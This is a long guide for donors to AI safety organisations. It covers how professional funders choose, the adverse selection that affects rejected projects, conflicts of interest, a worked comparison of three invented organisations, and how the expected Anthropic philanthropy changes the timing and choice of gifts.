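The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most formal procedure, which it calls the S-process. In its 2025 round, twelve recommenders advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million. Each recommender states how much good an application's first dollar would do and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. An algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving some of the money to the application where that recommender thinks it would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

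Suppose Ana and Ben have $400,000 to divide between three organisations, in steps of $100,000. They give each successive step these values:

| Organisation | Ana's values for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 | Ben's values for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Y | 7, 5, 1 | 9, 4, 2 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 3, 1 |

1. Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to X, which she values at 10.
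2. Ben gives $100,000 to Y, which he values at 9.
3. X and Y have each had their first $100,000, so Ana compares X's second step (6) with Y's second (5) and chooses X.
4. Ben compares Z's first step (7) with Y's second (4) and chooses Z.

X ends up with $200,000, and Y and Z with $100,000 each. If Ana and Ben had averaged their values instead, X and Y would have received $200,000 each and Z nothing. Taking turns lets one recommender fund a project that the other considers worthless. This suits a field where a few projects may account for most of the value and experts disagree about which ones. Taking turns is riskier when the other recommender thinks the project is harmful, because in this simple version Ana can't stop Ben from funding it.

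The real procedure has some safeguards. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), recommenders adjust their values as they talk to one another. The funder similarly states how much they value deferring to each recommender, and in 2025 could also make final changes. The fund created an artificial recommender from the average of everyone's values, so the funder can give some weight to consensus.

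Stating values this way forces recommenders to think about marginal donations. A recommender who admires X but thinks it can use only $200,000 well can record both opinions, which a single score for X would hide. However, the values are still judgements, and the algorithm can't correct them.

### A refused applicant's criticism

In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, published a long critique of professional funders. He argued that they award hundreds of millions of dollars by intuition. Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and Macroscopic Ventures had all turned CAIP down, and by the time he published, he could no longer pay his staff. He said he would return full-time if funding became available, and his proposals would move money from research to advocacy groups like his.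 These are good reasons to check his claims, and readers can check some of them because he published much of the correspondence.

Open Philanthropy told him that it thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas, but that the group's counterfactual impact fell short of its especially high bar for lobbying organisations. It also had doubts about CAIP's political skills. Longview wrote that it had found more promising policy projects than its donors could fund. One SFF recommender had mostly deferred to people in Washington. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection, and Macroscopic Ventures gave no reasons. None of these funders gave him a score or told him how many meetings or changes to bills they expected for about $2 million.

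His second complaint was that the funders' AI safety staff lacked experience at traditional foundations. He checked LinkedIn profiles and official biographies for all five funders and found nobody on those staffs who had worked as a grantmaker at one, though he may have missed someone by relying on these sources. He suggested that Longview's AI team ask for help from a colleague who works on nuclear weapons and had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large traditional foundation.

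Years of practice may not make up for this, because AI grantmakers rarely find out whether they chose well. A grantmaker who funds a governance paper can see that it came out and that colleagues liked it, but can see this a hundred times without getting better at lowering the risk from AI.

He sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. By his account, several corrected factual errors, but nobody showed him formal criteria. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund had formalised criteria, and that the manager's own fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that lobbyists judged by their number of meetings would arrange hundreds of useless ones. A commenter replied to his call for more staff that few competent people want to make grants full-time, and that assessing part-time candidates takes almost as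 long as assessing full-time ones, though they do much less work.

### Written scores or judgement

The director had spent five years helping about 30 counties award money for homelessness services. Applicants knew in advance how they would be scored. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing the flats it had promised, 3 for getting clients health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where no number was available, independent judges scored detailed descriptions and the organisers averaged their scores. The counties published every score.

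Some funds do have formal criteria. A homelessness funder can count how many people sleep in clean beds, and raising that number is good in itself. But when a funder gives an alignment organisation 8 points for briefing Congress, the 8 is itself a guess about how much the briefing is worth.

Adding points can also favour the wrong group. Suppose a funder scores two groups out of 5 on theory of change, track record, staff and budget. Group A gets 0, 5, 5 and 5, and group B gets 4, 3, 4 and 3. Group A wins by 15 points to 14, although the funder's own score of 0 for its theory of change means its work can't lower the risk at all. Each step in a theory of change depends on the others, so it makes more sense to multiply the scores, which gives 0 for A and 144 for B. Even then, a funder shouldn't treat a score of 144 as twice as good as 72.

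Written scores are more useful for keeping a funder consistent. A grantmaker who likes a founder can easily decide afterwards that staff quality matters most. This is harder if they set the criteria before reading the proposals and scored every applicant on each one. Applicants benefit too, because they can use the criteria to plan their work or decide not to apply. CAIP's director would let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why, so he disagrees with the defenders of judgement less than it seems. He estimates that if Open Philanthropy had a typical foundation's overheads, 5 per cent of them would provide at least $600,000 a year for such a system, which seems affordable.

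One grantmaker once suggested to the director that funders should compare projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but has since concluded that correct calculations are too difficult and that funders mostly have to make qualitative guesses. The director replied that if funders can't even estimate the order of magnitude, they should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. But anyone who can't estimate the effect of a single project will struggle just as much to show that advocacy is the best category. His case for writing down criteria is much stronger than his case that those criteria would favour advocacy.

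### What a refusal says about a project

If professional funders choose at all well, the projects still looking for money afterwards will be worse on average than all those that applied. This adverse selection is the main reason for a small donor to be wary of an appeal.

Imagine 100 projects, of which 30 are good and 70 are poor. A funder reads them all and backs 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones. It pays for 24 good projects and 14 poor ones, so 63 per cent of its choices are good. It leaves behind 6 good projects and 56 poor ones. The chance that a project still seeking money is good depends on what happened to it:

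| Projects the donor sees | Chance that one is good |
|---|---|
| All 100, before any funder has chosen | 30% |
| Those left after one funder read them all | 10% |
| Those left after a second funder, equally skilled and independent, also read them | 3% |
| Those left after one funder that had time to read only half | 22% |

If a donor who works independently and is as skilled as the funder likes one of the 62 rejected projects, the chance that it is good rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The donor's approval and the funder's refusal cancel out, so the chance is the same as before either of them judged the project. The donor would do better to copy the funder's choices, 63 per cent of which are good, provided those projects can still use more money.

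The table also shows why the number of refusals can mislead. If the second funder merely asks the first for its opinion, its refusal adds no evidence and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The SFF recommender who deferred to people in Washington may have been repeating an opinion that had already influenced the other funders. The lack of a grant is also no evidence if the funder never read an application. Organisations often have no grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, only because they never applied. A grantmaker who knew both Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund once estimated that only about 10 per cent of the Fund's better applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

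### Why good projects go without money

An occasional recommender for SFF asked Coefficient Giving why it was short of grantmakers when he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A manager replied that a group Coefficient Giving admires may still lack money for several reasons. The group may want a wider range of funders, or it may be able to do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires. It may have found new uses for money soon after a grant, when Coefficient Giving's staff have no time to look again. It may also still be waiting in the queue.

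Only one of these reasons counts against giving, which is that the extra money would do too little good. Even then, a donor whose next-best option is weaker than Coefficient Giving's can still do more good by funding the group.

Funding decisions also depend on timing when a fund uses a threshold. The Long-Term Future Fund would have funded a project with an average score of 2.6 when its threshold was 2.5, but rejected the same project when the threshold was 2.9. The fund reported in 2023 that its higher threshold would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

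Small projects have a harder time getting funded because investigating a request for $10,000 can take almost as long as investigating one for $1 million. Even funders that want small projects run out of time. Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says many of the rest had great ideas, but the organisers couldn't always investigate them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest or lacked the money.

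A funder's politics can exclude a project too. In the comments on *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the limits were fuzzy and that Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors. He thought millions of dollars were available for this work but good projects were scarce. A critic replied that Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do it, partly because Good Ventures' preferences had discouraged them. Both may be right, since people who expect to be refused funding are less likely to start organisations. A donor with good contacts among conservatives could find out better than most whether such people exist.

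Funders can also disagree. Apart Research said in 2025 that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had little chance to answer the funder's doubts. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $115,000 that June. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge gave it $200,000 to measure how AI models manipulate people, for the EU's AI Office. These grants show that one funder's limited interest doesn't settle whether an organisation is worth funding, though they don't prove that Open Philanthropy was wrong.

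Donors should therefore ask an organisation where it has applied, when, and what each funder said, then check the answers with one of those funders. Adverse selection is less of a concern if a project has never applied anywhere. Nanda gave this reason when he paid $60,000 towards a blogging fellowship that he thought had been overlooked. If three funders each investigated a project thoroughly and independently found the same flaw, a donor needs a very good reason to disagree.

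### One attempt to evaluate the field in a week

In 2025, Lydia Nottingham tried to assess AI safety organisations without relying on professional funders. She wanted to find out whether Manifund could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. She first narrowed more than 50 nonprofits to those working on ways to make very advanced AI safe, because she thought their work was the hardest for outsiders to judge and that other funders were neglecting its evaluation. That left 13 organisations, six of which were publicly asking for donations.

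She couldn't rank the six. *GiveWell for AI safety* explains that often the only information available was the organisation's own appeal, and sometimes the fact that it hadn't received money elsewhere. She could see that Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a research group, but not why it hadn't funded others on her list, or even whether they had applied. Manifund didn't have the staff to investigate every organisation.

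Timaeus is an example of what an early donor can add. Manifund's start-up grant reached the group several months before Open Philanthropy's money did. If the early grant let Timaeus produce the results that persuaded Open Philanthropy, a small sum had a large effect. If Open Philanthropy would have funded the group anyway, the grant only saved some time.

Nottingham proposed that organisations explain why they had not found money elsewhere and that funders publish their criteria. She also wanted experts to comment on projects, anonymously if necessary, and suggested one-click verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team". Donors would learn from such a verdict why a project had been refused, and a donor who knew that the team had since changed could give with much more confidence.

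Her difficulties show that a newcomer working from public information can spend a week on the field and still be unable to choose between six organisations. But she spent only about 20 hours on the evaluation, so this doesn't mean that the task is impossible.

### Reviewing applications in public

Brooks and his colleagues at grantmaking.ai are trying to make more of this information public. The site gives each organisation a profile that lists its funding needs, and experienced reviewers and ordinary users can endorse or discuss it. Brooks hopes a newcomer with $500,000 could quickly find about 15 projects that still need money and that several people they trust consider excellent.

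The $1 million test round opened in June 2026 with money from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Marcus Abramovitch were to review the applications and aimed to decide by 28 July. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* explains that most of each application would be public, and that $100,000 of the budget would go to the best commenters to grant to others. Grantees have to publish short updates every quarter.

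One commenter worried that reviewers would be swayed by the first few comments or by famous names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately first. The organisers had considered hiding reviews from other reviewers but decided against it for this round. Seeing each other's reviews could make the group less accurate. Suppose each of three reviewers judges a project correctly 70 per cent of the time. If they decide separately, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If two copy whoever posts first, all three agree and are right only 70 per cent of the time, although unanimous approval looks more convincing than a split vote.

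Brooks lists other possible downsides, such as people gaming the platform or poor reviews steering money to harmful projects, but he thinks all of them are manageable. He had not decided what to do about negative comments, which can hurt people but are often the most useful. When critics stay silent, a bad project will look better than a good one if its team has more friends. The site offers private comments to funders who get in touch, and a donor should ask for them before relying on the public ones.

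A list of winners can't show whether public review leads to better choices. To test that, the organisers would have to record reviewers' private scores before the discussion and check a year or two later whether those or the final scores better predicted the projects' progress.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a project often have a connection to it. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 through Manifund and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Ethan Perez gave Forethought $100,000 because its ideas had greatly influenced his research. His experience is evidence that the ideas are useful, but he also benefits if Forethought produces more of them.

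The same few people also hold several roles. All three reviewers for grantmaking.ai are Manifund regrantors. Manifund pays out the site's grants, and its founder, Austin Chen, who is also a regrantor, advises the site. Kidd runs a programme whose graduates are likely to apply for these grants. If a project has support from a regrantor, a grantmaking.ai reviewer and a MATS mentor, a donor should check that these are three different people.

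Dependence on one source of money is harder to see. Open Philanthropy provided about 45 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, and the fund was trying to become more independent. A critic of Muehlhauser's post guessed that Good Ventures gave about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser denied this. The critic also suspected that an organisation could lose its grant for publicly criticising Good Ventures. Muehlhauser shared examples of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies, which are some evidence of independence from the companies but not from the foundation.

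In a small field, excluding everyone with a connection would leave few qualified judges, and at Astral Codex Ten such conflicts kept some good projects from getting money. The better safeguard is for grantmakers to disclose the connection and have someone without one approve the grant.

### Who should delegate

CAIP's director suggested that medium-sized donors hire their own analyst, who might need three months and $50,000 to assess one round of applications. If the analyst's choices do k times as much good per dollar as the professionals' choices, and the analysis costs C, a donor with a budget of G comes out ahead when

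k × (G − C) > G.

For a cost of $50,000, the smallest budget that justifies hiring an analyst is:

| Good per dollar, compared with the professionals' choices | Break-even budget |
|---|---|
| 2 times | $100,000 |
| 1.5 times | $150,000 |
| 1.2 times | $300,000 |
| 1.1 times | $550,000 |

The director thought hiring an analyst could start to make sense at $100,000 if the analyst's choices were twice as good. At that size, half the money goes to the analyst, so the donor only breaks even. Doubling the good done per dollar is also a lot to expect from someone who needs to learn the field first, so most donors with less than several hundred thousand dollars should share an analyst or do without one.

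Someone with $500 or $5,000 and no special knowledge will usually do best by giving to a fund whose managers share their worldview. They can also choose organisations themselves, using the professionals' evaluations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that recommenders wanted to make beyond the amount Tallinn provided. Adverse selection is much weaker among these organisations, because experts have evaluated them and want them to receive more money. A donor still has to check whether someone else has since filled the gap.

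According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF also promises to match outside gifts to some organisations, for example with $2 for every $1. A $1,000 gift then brings in another $2,000, but only if other donors would not have used up the pledge anyway. The $2,000 also has an opportunity cost, since Tallinn or another funder could have spent it elsewhere.

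Delegating makes less sense for a donor who disagrees with the professionals about something important, such as whether outside checks can restrain AI companies. Money given to their fund would pay for a plan the donor doesn't believe in. The donor should still ask them for facts, because a grantmaker with a different worldview may still know, for example, that an organisation is about to lose its lead researcher.

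Small donors have the clearest advantage when they know something that professional funders don't. A university lecturer who has watched a student work for three years knows more about that student than a fund manager can learn from an application. If the student needs $8,000 to finish a safety project and no funder has considered the project, the lecturer has good reason to pay for it directly, provided they would do the same for a student they liked less.

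## How can a donor decide between organisations in practice?

Most donors have to choose between several organisations they know only a little about. This section follows one example of that choice, in which a donor has $50,000 and a research group, a training programme and a policy group have all asked for it. The organisations and all the numbers about them are invented.

### Stating a worldview and three theories of change

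The donor starts by writing down a worldview made up of three beliefs: people have about ten years before AI could cause a catastrophe, AI companies will usually fix a dangerous fault if somebody shows it to them, and there is an even chance that governments would enforce a law on AI testing. Each belief matters more for one organisation than for the others. The donor leaves out the overall probability of catastrophe because it affects all three organisations about equally.

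The next step is to set out each organisation's theory of change. The research group has a prototype test that detects when an AI model is hiding what it does. The group wants to finish the test so that an AI company will run it and fix a fault the company would otherwise have missed. The training programme wants to mentor newcomers who will then do safety research. The policy group wants to draft a clause that requires independent testing of powerful models, find a legislator to put it in a bill, and see the government enforce it.

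The donor then asks each organisation what it would do with another $50,000, and picks one indicator for each link in the chain. The percentages in the table are the donor's guesses.

| | Research group | Training programme | Policy group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the next $50,000 buys | An engineer for four months | Two extra places | A part-time legal drafter for six months |
| First link and its indicator | The group finishes the test: outsiders can run the software (80%) | Graduates work on safety: their jobs a year later (75%) | A legislator adopts the clause: the text of the bill (20%) |
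| Second link and its indicator | A company fixes a fault: an engineer there confirms it (25%) | – | The bill passes: the published law (25%) |
| Third link and its indicator | – | – | The government enforces it: a company changes a release (50%) |
| Chance of the same result without the gift | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Good done by success, in researchers | 10 | 1 per graduate | 200 |

The unit is the good that one additional safety researcher would do under this worldview. The central estimates are:

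- research group: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.0
- training programme: 2 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.6
- policy group: 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 2.0

No indicator supports the values of 10 for a repaired fault and 200 for an enforced law. The donor based them loosely on the medians in Scott Alexander's survey. To the donor, one repaired fault seemed worth half as much as a 5-point improvement in a big company's approach to safety, and an enforced law seemed worth about three times as much as a similar improvement in US policy. Someone else could easily have chosen 50 for the law, which would have put the policy group last.

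### From ranges to a ranking

The donor now gives each estimate a range that should contain the true value about two times in three. The training programme has the narrowest range, because the donor can look up the graduates it has already placed. The policy group has the widest, because its estimate is the product of five guesses, including one about the value of a law that doesn't exist yet.

The donor uses these ranges to decide how far to shrink each estimate towards what is typical. At the survey's price of $125,000 per researcher, a typical gift of $50,000 is worth 0.4 researchers. The donor assumes that about two-thirds of organisations are within a factor of three of that. The results in the last two columns are averages.

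| | Low | Central | High | After shrinking | Under the second worldview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training programme | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Policy group | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

The policy group's raw estimate was twice the research group's, but after shrinking it is only 9 per cent higher. Even a 4 per cent chance that the clause would do as much harm as it was meant to do good would eliminate that difference.

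In the second, gloomier worldview, people have five years instead of ten, and the chance that governments would enforce the law is 10 per cent instead of 50. Every policy group of this kind is then worth a fifth as much, so the donor divides both the estimate and the typical value by five, and the final figure falls from 0.94 to 0.19. The programme's trainees need two years before they can do useful research. At the 20 per cent discount rate from the Center for AI Safety's models, their research before a five-year cut-off would be worth about 59 per cent as much as their research before a ten-year one. The research group's test would be ready within a year and doesn't depend on governments, so the group's figure stays the same.

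The ranking has changed from policy, research, training to research, training, policy. The donor can choose without being certain of either worldview. The policy group has the highest average only if the first worldview has a probability of more than about 90 per cent. This donor would put it at 60 per cent, which gives averages of 0.86 for the research group, 0.64 for the policy group and 0.54 for the training programme.

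One phone call could still overturn this ranking. If an engineer at an AI company says that the test duplicates one the company already has, the donor might lower the chance of a repaired fault from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. The research group would then fall to about 0.45 and come last. The call is a better use of the donor's time than further adjusting the estimated value of the law.

### What to ask the organisations

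A donor can send the same questions to every organisation and compare the answers.

- **How long could you keep going if no more money came in?** With two months left, a gift may stop good staff from leaving, though the donor should find out why better-informed funders let things get so tight. With three years left, the gift mainly postpones the next appeal.
- **Whom else have you asked, and what did they say?** A refusal with a reason lets the donor check whether the reason still holds. Adverse selection is a concern only if the funders looked closely before they declined.
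- **What would you add with $50,000 more, and what would you cut with $50,000 less?** The answers show what a marginal donation does. An organisation that would add another conference but cut its best researcher has probably not thought about its priorities, or is trying to frighten the donor.
- **Who would do this work if you didn't?** Staff who can name a rival and explain the difference usually know their field. If they say that nobody else would, the donor should ask why not.
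- **Which results in the next year would count as failure?** If nothing would, a donor can learn nothing from the results. "Fewer than three papers" is a weak answer, because the group controls how many papers it writes. "No company outside our circle of friends has run the test" is much better.

The question about cuts can encourage bad behaviour. Zvi, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) three times, argues that donors who consider only what their own money would add reward organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk. A group that spends little and protects its core work appears to need less. He also thinks that people who have done exceptional work deserve some support beyond what their next project seems to be worth. A donor can instead ask for a list of planned activities in order of priority, with the cost of each. This provides most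 of the same information, and the group gains nothing by threatening to close its best project.

Balsa Research does not work on AI, but its fundraising letter is an example of a useful answer. Its founder, Zvi (2026), published the letter in *Giving Tuesday*. Balsa wants to repeal the Jones Act, a US law that restricts shipping between American ports. It usually raises about $100,000 a year. With $250,000 it could carry on much as now and hire a part-time editor, and $650,000 would pay for as much growth as it considers realistic in 12 months. The editor would cost about $40,000 and an additional full-time analyst about $150,000. Balsa also admits mistakes in the letter. It spent around $60,000 on two teams of academics who have produced no meaningful results so far, and it thinks it should have hired somebody in Washington sooner.

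The same letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who calculates that the funder's usual standard would justify spending $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. To meet that standard, $650,000 has to raise the chance by about 0.4 percentage points. The calculation is not neutral evidence, because a policy group is quoting a favourable figure in its own appeal, but it gives a donor a specific claim to question. The invented policy group could offer a similar calculation for its clause.

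Some organisations don't answer donors' questions. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, did not reply when Michael Dickens emailed to ask about its finances. He could still see that SFF had listed it among the groups that could use more money. If a smaller, less known organisation had not replied, he would have had no information about whether it needed money.

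How much research a donor should do depends on the size of the donation. Zvi advises people giving an amount that is large for them to do research in proportion. He advises people who might otherwise give nothing to check only as much as is worth their time.

### One organisation or several

An equal split between the research group and the policy group, which many donors would choose, would do 0.75 researchers' worth of good on the figures above. That is 13 per cent less than giving all $50,000 to the research group, and the shortfall might be larger, since $25,000 pays for only half of the engineer's contract and half a test may be useless.

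A donor who cares only about expected impact should keep giving to the best organisation until its next dollar is worth less than the next dollar at the second best. In this example, splitting would make sense only once the research group's last dollar was worth 26 per cent less than its first. A gift of $50,000 seldom reduces the value of an extra dollar that much at an organisation with a budget of a million or more. But a foundation with $20 million would run out of good uses at the first organisation long before it ran out of money.

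Donors often split their money between organisations because they are afraid of backing a failure. Splitting makes it more likely that some of the money achieves something, but it lowers the expected impact, and the donor's peace of mind doesn't benefit anyone else. Thousands of other donors already spread the field's money over many organisations, so one small donor adds almost nothing to that spread by splitting too.

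A donor still has some good reasons to split a donation. The most obvious is that an organisation may need less than the donor has to give. Zvi's 2025 list sorted organisations by whether they could use under about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. In the smallest group, $50,000 could cover anywhere from a fifth of an organisation's need to all of it. Zvi wouldn't worry much about giving slightly too much, since the extra money spares the staff some fundraising.

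The rules on donations can also force a split. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts to charity. The fund can't give to political groups, so he has to decide separately where to give the fund's money and where to give the rest. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, told him that its political committee depends on small donors because the law caps what each person may give. A donor who reaches a cap has to give any further money elsewhere. Matching offers have limits too. SFF promised to match gifts made in 2025 to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade up to $900,000.

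A small second gift can help a donor learn about a new organisation, because some groups send donors detailed updates. Someone who gives $2,000 this year may learn enough to judge the group properly next year, though it makes sense to ask first whether the group would send the updates without a gift. Donors who all follow the same published ranking have another reason to split their giving, because together they could give the top organisation far more than it can use, even though no single donor would.

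A donor who splits money between policy groups may fund groups that undo each other's work. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* lists several pairs of conflicting strategies, such as cooperating with AI companies or opposing them, and pressing for strict rules now or taking time to write careful ones.

In a comment on Manifund, Dickens praised the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) but gave it nothing because his budget was limited, and recommended it to foundations instead. By 2025 CAIP could no longer pay its staff. His reasoning about his own money was sound, but a donor who passes over a group in the hope that a larger funder will support it should check whether any funder intends to.

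### The money from Anthropic

The donor is choosing in December 2026, a month after Anthropic listed its shares. The company reached a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

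Nonprofits are preparing to grow, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Estimates of total giving are rough and go out of date quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. That is a third of the present figure for the pledges. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees would together intend to give about $37 billion a year. The economist Arnold Kling quotes her in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, but would rather the donors invested the money in businesses.

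Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Grantmakers in the field now direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so even 2 per cent of $37 billion, or $740 million, could double that. But donors may not give as much as they intend to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, drew the obvious conclusion for small donors before the listing. If a lot of money will soon pour into the charities a person cares about, that person's dollars are worth more now than they will be next year. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar falls in proportion as spending rises. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that spending on the research group's kind of work triples next year, and a 50 per cent chance that it stays the same.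 Someone who invests the $50,000 for a year at 10 per cent can then expect

1.1 × (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.73

of the good that giving today would do. Waiting is better only if the extra year lets the donor find an organisation at least 36 per cent more cost-effective. That is a fairly low bar for a beginner who knows little about the field, and a high one for a donor who has already done the work. The loss from waiting is also smaller if what counts is total effort over many years, because one rich year raises that total by much less than a factor of three.

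The strongest argument for keeping money back is that the AI boom could end. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that leading AI companies lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter asked Claude, which estimated 10 per cent, though the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest funders, have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could hit old and new donors together. If a dollar were worth three times as much after a crash as it is today, a 10 per cent chance of a crash would raise the 0.73 to about 0.99, and the donor could reasonably give now or wait. But another commenter thought that money might matter less after a crash, because slower AI progress would leave more time. If a dollar were worth only as much as it is today, the figure would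 be 0.77. A fund full of technology shares is also a poor place for a reserve, which is only useful if it keeps its value through the crash.

Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a conversation between Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, suggests that donors may do a lot of good by waiting until AI systems can do most research themselves, then paying for them to work on important problems. If the cost of a year of research fell from $100,000 to $1,000, a donor who waited could buy a hundred times as much. The advice is mainly for the wealthy, who have to spread their giving over time anyway. A small donor who follows it is betting that they will recognise the right moment, that there will still be time to act on the results, and that AI companies and governments won't already be paying for the same work.

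The new money affects which organisation to choose as well as when to give. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, groups such as PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to get much of it, because people who work in the AI industry may not want to fund its critics. So a gift to such a group next year would probably be worth about as much as one today. Independent testers are more likely to receive some of the new money. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, has written that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

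This matters to the invented research group because it builds tests. If an Anthropic employee will probably pay for the engineer in the spring, the donor's gift only brings the test forward by a few months. Raising the estimated chance that the work would happen without the gift from 50 to 80 per cent lowers the group's figure from 0.86 to 0.59, just below the policy group's 0.64. The donor therefore asks the group whether it expects such a gift. The group answers that it has no such donor in view and that the engineer will otherwise take another job in January. The donor confirms the engineer's plans with the engineer and gives the whole $50,000 now.

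### How three donors explained their choices

Real donors rarely set out their numbers like this, but some publish their reasons. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens explains why he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, thinks no existing plan is likely to work and considers a global ban on superintelligent AI the least bad option. He had looked for a grantmaker he could trust with the decision but found none.

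Dickens chose PauseAI US because it did things he thought somebody should do and almost nobody else did, and because no grantmaker supported it. A gift displaces little when few others do or fund the work, but they may have stayed away because it is ineffective. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. If she were right, the refusal would not be evidence against the group, but she is not a neutral source. Dickens had also reviewed studies of protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, although the good studies covered nationwide protests and he found none on small ones.

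Richard Ngo divided his money much more widely. In *my 2025 donations so far* (2025), he lists $100,000 to Lightcone, $50,000 to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, about $25,000 towards a public debate in London and several other gifts. He gave to Lightcone largely because he respects Oliver Habryka's thinking and judgement, and to the research group because he respects Jan Kulveit's. This may be an excellent way to choose for someone who has known both men's work for years, but a donor who copied Ngo without knowing their work would have to take his assessment of them on trust.

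Lightcone was Zvi's first choice in 2025 too, for a different reason. He thinks that losing LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue, would be a serious and needless mistake. Lightcone costs about $3 million a year to run, part of which the venue earns back, and he thinks it could make good use of more than ten times that $3 million. He discloses that he has long relationships with everyone involved, publishes on LessWrong and sits on the board of a charity that used to house Lightcone. He also judges an organisation's quality separately from its need for money. He had the highest confidence in the AI Futures Project, but listed its funding needs as "None Right Now".

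Zvi tells readers to give where they have local knowledge and not to let him or anyone else decide for them what is important. At SFF he gave low priority to training programmes because he expected other funders to cover them, though he thought the money coming from AI companies' employees made it more attractive to create new places for that money to go. In December 2026 he wrote that he had not had time to renew his full list. He had warned in the 2025 edition that the funding needs might soon be out of date, so they are worth checking again before donating.

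Dickens is the easiest of the three to learn from, because a reader can disagree with a particular step. Readers who expect a ban to fail can stop at his first page, and those who share his worldview can go straight to the evidence on small protests.

### Looking back after a year

The donor should save the two tables, the date and the answers to the questions on the day of the gift. Memory is unreliable, and a year later the donor will be tempted to believe that whatever the research group achieved was the original plan.

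The first check is whether outsiders can run the test. Suppose 90 per cent of very good groups would have reached that point by now, and 60 per cent of ordinary ones. Success then multiplies the odds that this group is very good by 1.5, while failure cuts them to a quarter. The donor should therefore react more to a missed deadline than to a kept one, after asking what caused it. The donor thought it only 25 per cent likely that a company would fix a fault even if the test worked, so it would not be surprising if none had done so yet. If a company has, the donor can ask an engineer there whether they would have found the fault without the test.

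The donor can also email each of the two organisations that received nothing to ask what happened next. If the training programme filled both extra places anyway, it needed the money less than it claimed, and if the policy group hired its drafter with someone else's grant, the donor has learned how other funders respond. Few donors have better evidence about what happens without their money.

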